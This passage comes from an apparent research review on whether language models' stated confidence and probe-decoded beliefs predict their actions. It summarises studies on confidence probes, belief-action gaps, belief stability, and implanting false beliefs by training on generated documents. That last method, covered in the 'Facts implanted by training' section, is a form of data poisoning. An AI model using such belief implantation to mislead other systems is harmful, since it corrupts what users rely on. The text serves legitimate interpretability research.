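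To account for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median concordance of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer. It may instead contain mistakes. A model that is overconfident about chemistry will report high confidence in its chemistry answers and commit to them even when they are wrong. Kumaran accepts that a confidence report can be badly wrong about the truth and still be a confidence report.

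Kumaran fitted probes to the activations of Gemma 4 31B immediately after it answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer rather than abstain, with a concordance of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right, with a concordance of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma had answered, a probe for commitment reached only 0.68, so the question's difficulty or topic can't explain most of the later probe's success.

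Gemma's activations indicated what it would do if given the option to abstain, even before it had that option, as one would expect of a disposition. This reduces the worry that offering a model a choice might create the opinion that the choice is supposed to reveal.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction based on its stated confidence, after removing whatever that direction shared with the one for token probabilities. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This direction came from activations in the first stage, where there was no option to abstain, so it can't simply have been a tendency to pick that option. The result is therefore better evidence that a state related to confidence affects the decision than the earlier steering experiment was.

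If these results hold generally, it is partly misleading to contrast what a model says with what it does. A stated 90% would reflect, imperfectly, the same internal state that leads the model to stand by its answer. This would fit Ramsey's view, which measured credence by its effect on choices. For the developer, the agent's 90% would be a better guide to whether the agent will stick to "unused" than to whether the folder is unused.

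Kumaran's experiment may not be much of a guide to deletion, though. Committing in that experiment means letting a user see an answer, so the "action" is itself a statement. An agent could be ready to tell a developer that a folder is unused but not to delete it.

### Information that doesn't reach the action

Okcu and colleagues studied more ordinary actions in a grid world. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b moved around a 9-by-9 grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Across 3,194 decisions, the researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves.

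They then measured the belief-action gap, which is the expected value a model gives up by not taking the best action according to its own estimated beliefs and values. If the coding agent's credence that a folder is unused is 0.9 and there is a backup, deleting the folder is worth 0.5 and leaving it is worth 0, so an agent that leaves it has a gap of 0.5. Without a backup, leaving the folder is the best choice, so an agent that leaves it has a gap of 0.

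When Okcu and colleagues forced gpt-oss-20b to move without reasoning, the average gap was 0.467, compared with 0.268 after reasoning. But the probes decoded less certain beliefs about the model's location after reasoning. The entropy of these beliefs, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. They conclude that reasoning can bring a model's actions into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more certain.

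This conclusion calls for caution because, before reasoning, the inferred values predicted the model's moves in new situations only 29.2% of the time, while guessing among four moves would score 25%. After reasoning, they were right 45.2% of the time. Some of the large initial gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's preferences, or from the model having few stable preferences to estimate.

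In situations that weren't in the probes' training data, their accuracy at identifying the model's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. The model's internal estimate of its position may have become less certain, or the model may have stopped storing that information where the researchers were looking, since the whole grid was still in its prompt. The overall results were similar in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, which suggests that probe errors don't fully explain them.

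Changes in the model's preferred move had little to do with its reports about the grid. In the decisions where the researchers also had reports, the preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning. At least one of the model's six answers about the current situation changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of these cases. In 66 cases, the model switched from a good move to a worse one while all six answers stayed correct.

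Editing the text of the reasoning had a much stronger effect than editing the activations. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that move every time if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or higher. Editing the activations to steer the model towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random edit of the same size. The researchers note that other edits to the activations might have worked. But for a model that reasons in words, what it has just written can be one of the main causes of what it does next.

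In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found information inside models that had no obvious effect on their reports or results. They gave small open models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier step's answer with a wrong one. A probe could tell the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, with a concordance above 0.98 in all five versions tested. But its predictions of which errors would spoil the final answer were about as good as chance, with scores between 0.47 and 0.53. When the models were asked how confident they were, almost all their scores were extreme, and high-confidence answers were wrong about as often as low-confidence ones.

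Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, but "knowing" is a strong word. The activations may have registered that a number looked out of place without the model believing the step was wrong. The researchers say only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. The failure to predict wrong answers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without tampering. That left few cases where an inserted error could have made the difference.

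The state that this probe detects is very accurate by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, but it has not yet met their standard for use. An agent with a similar state for "this folder has no backup" would have the information it needed but might still delete the folder.

### Believed, disbelieved and suspended

Most probes sort sentences into true and false, so they have no category for suspended judgement. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use a probe with three categories, which they interpret as belief, disbelief and suspension. They trained it on true sentences, false sentences and sentences about things they had made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

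The made-up sentences are a questionable model of suspended judgement. Friedman thinks suspending judgement involves considering a question and remaining undecided. Someone who has never heard of Norminsk has no opinion about where it is, but they haven't considered the question either. The third category therefore seems closer to "unfamiliar" than to "undecided". A better example would be a question on which the model has plenty of evidence on both sides.

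Dies and colleagues use the three categories to measure how stable a model's beliefs are, an idea they take from Leitgeb. A belief either meets Leitgeb's condition or doesn't, so they use a fraction instead. For a believed sentence *P*, they take every other sentence *x* on the same subject that the model doesn't disbelieve, and use a probe on "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate the probability of *P* given *x*. The stability of *P* is the share of these sentences for which the probability of *P* stays above the belief threshold. If the probability of "Surat is in India" stays above the threshold for 880 out of 1,000 other sentences, its stability is 0.88.

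Across 12 models, typical average stability was 0.88 for beliefs about city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. The models also tended to have unusually stable or unstable beliefs about the same sentences.

These figures are hard to interpret because most of the sentences are unrelated. Learning where one city is should hardly affect anyone's opinion about another. If the probability of "Surat is in India" drops when an unrelated sentence comes before it, the belief may be fragile, or the probe may work less well on longer sentences. The threshold is also peculiar. Dies and colleagues set it at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any sentence it classified as believed. Because there are three categories, that can be as low as about one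 third.

They therefore checked the measure against behaviour. They paired beliefs that were about equally probable but differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But the differences were small, and in 24 of the 36 the uncertainty range included zero. Stability may well add information beyond a model's credence, but so far it is a poor guide to how any particular belief will hold up. The experiment also didn't vary the stakes, so it can't show whether a belief that survives an argument would also survive the loss of a backup.

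### Facts implanted by training

In all of these experiments, researchers have to infer what a model believes. They can instead give it a belief and see what changes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their most successful method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents, including news stories and textbook passages, written as if a claim were true.

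The training changed what the model did as well as what it said. When the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a cake recipe, it usually used the false temperature. The claim also influenced answers to questions that didn't mention it, such as how much a bakery should budget for maintaining its equipment. The training documents were neither answers to a user nor actions in a task, so the model couldn't simply have memorized what to say and, separately, what to do. A more natural explanation is that it learned one thing about cakes and used it both when answering and when acting.

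Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false claim in a model's prompt instead of training it on the claim. This affected the model's work on tasks too. But when the researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should answer according to what they really believed, the trained model mostly kept to the claim, while the prompted model often dropped it. The results were similar when another language model argued against the claim for four rounds.

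The prompted model behaved much like someone who accepts a claim without believing it. It used 450°F while that was the working assumption, but dropped the figure when asked what it really thought. Yet a standard truth probe generally classified the implanted claims as true in both models. This illustrates Friedman and Duede's worry, since a difference that the probe had missed appeared only when the circumstances changed.

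A stricter probe was better at separating false claims from real knowledge, but it also picked out most of the claims that the researchers had implanted by training. Only the most plausible implanted claims consistently went undetected. Slocum and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the others, because the probe may have been reacting to quirks of the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

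Training was less effective at instilling obviously false claims, and sometimes instilled them only in part. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the error. On Schwitzgebel's account, this would be an in-between case.

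Smith and colleagues caution that finding out what a model believes is still difficult when researchers have implanted the belief themselves. They have to use the same tests as for any other belief to check whether the training worked. The trained model could be playing the part of someone who lives in a world where cakes bake at 450°F, although its resistance to direct challenges makes this less likely.

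The method would still be useful in the folder example. Researchers could train one copy of a coding agent on documents that mention in passing that folders with a certain kind of name are always leftovers, and another copy on documents that say they are usually in use. They could then ask both copies how likely such a folder is to be unused, and give both the chance to delete it, with and without a backup. If the training changed the stated probability but not how often the copies deleted the folder, the agent's 90% would have little to do with how it treats folders.
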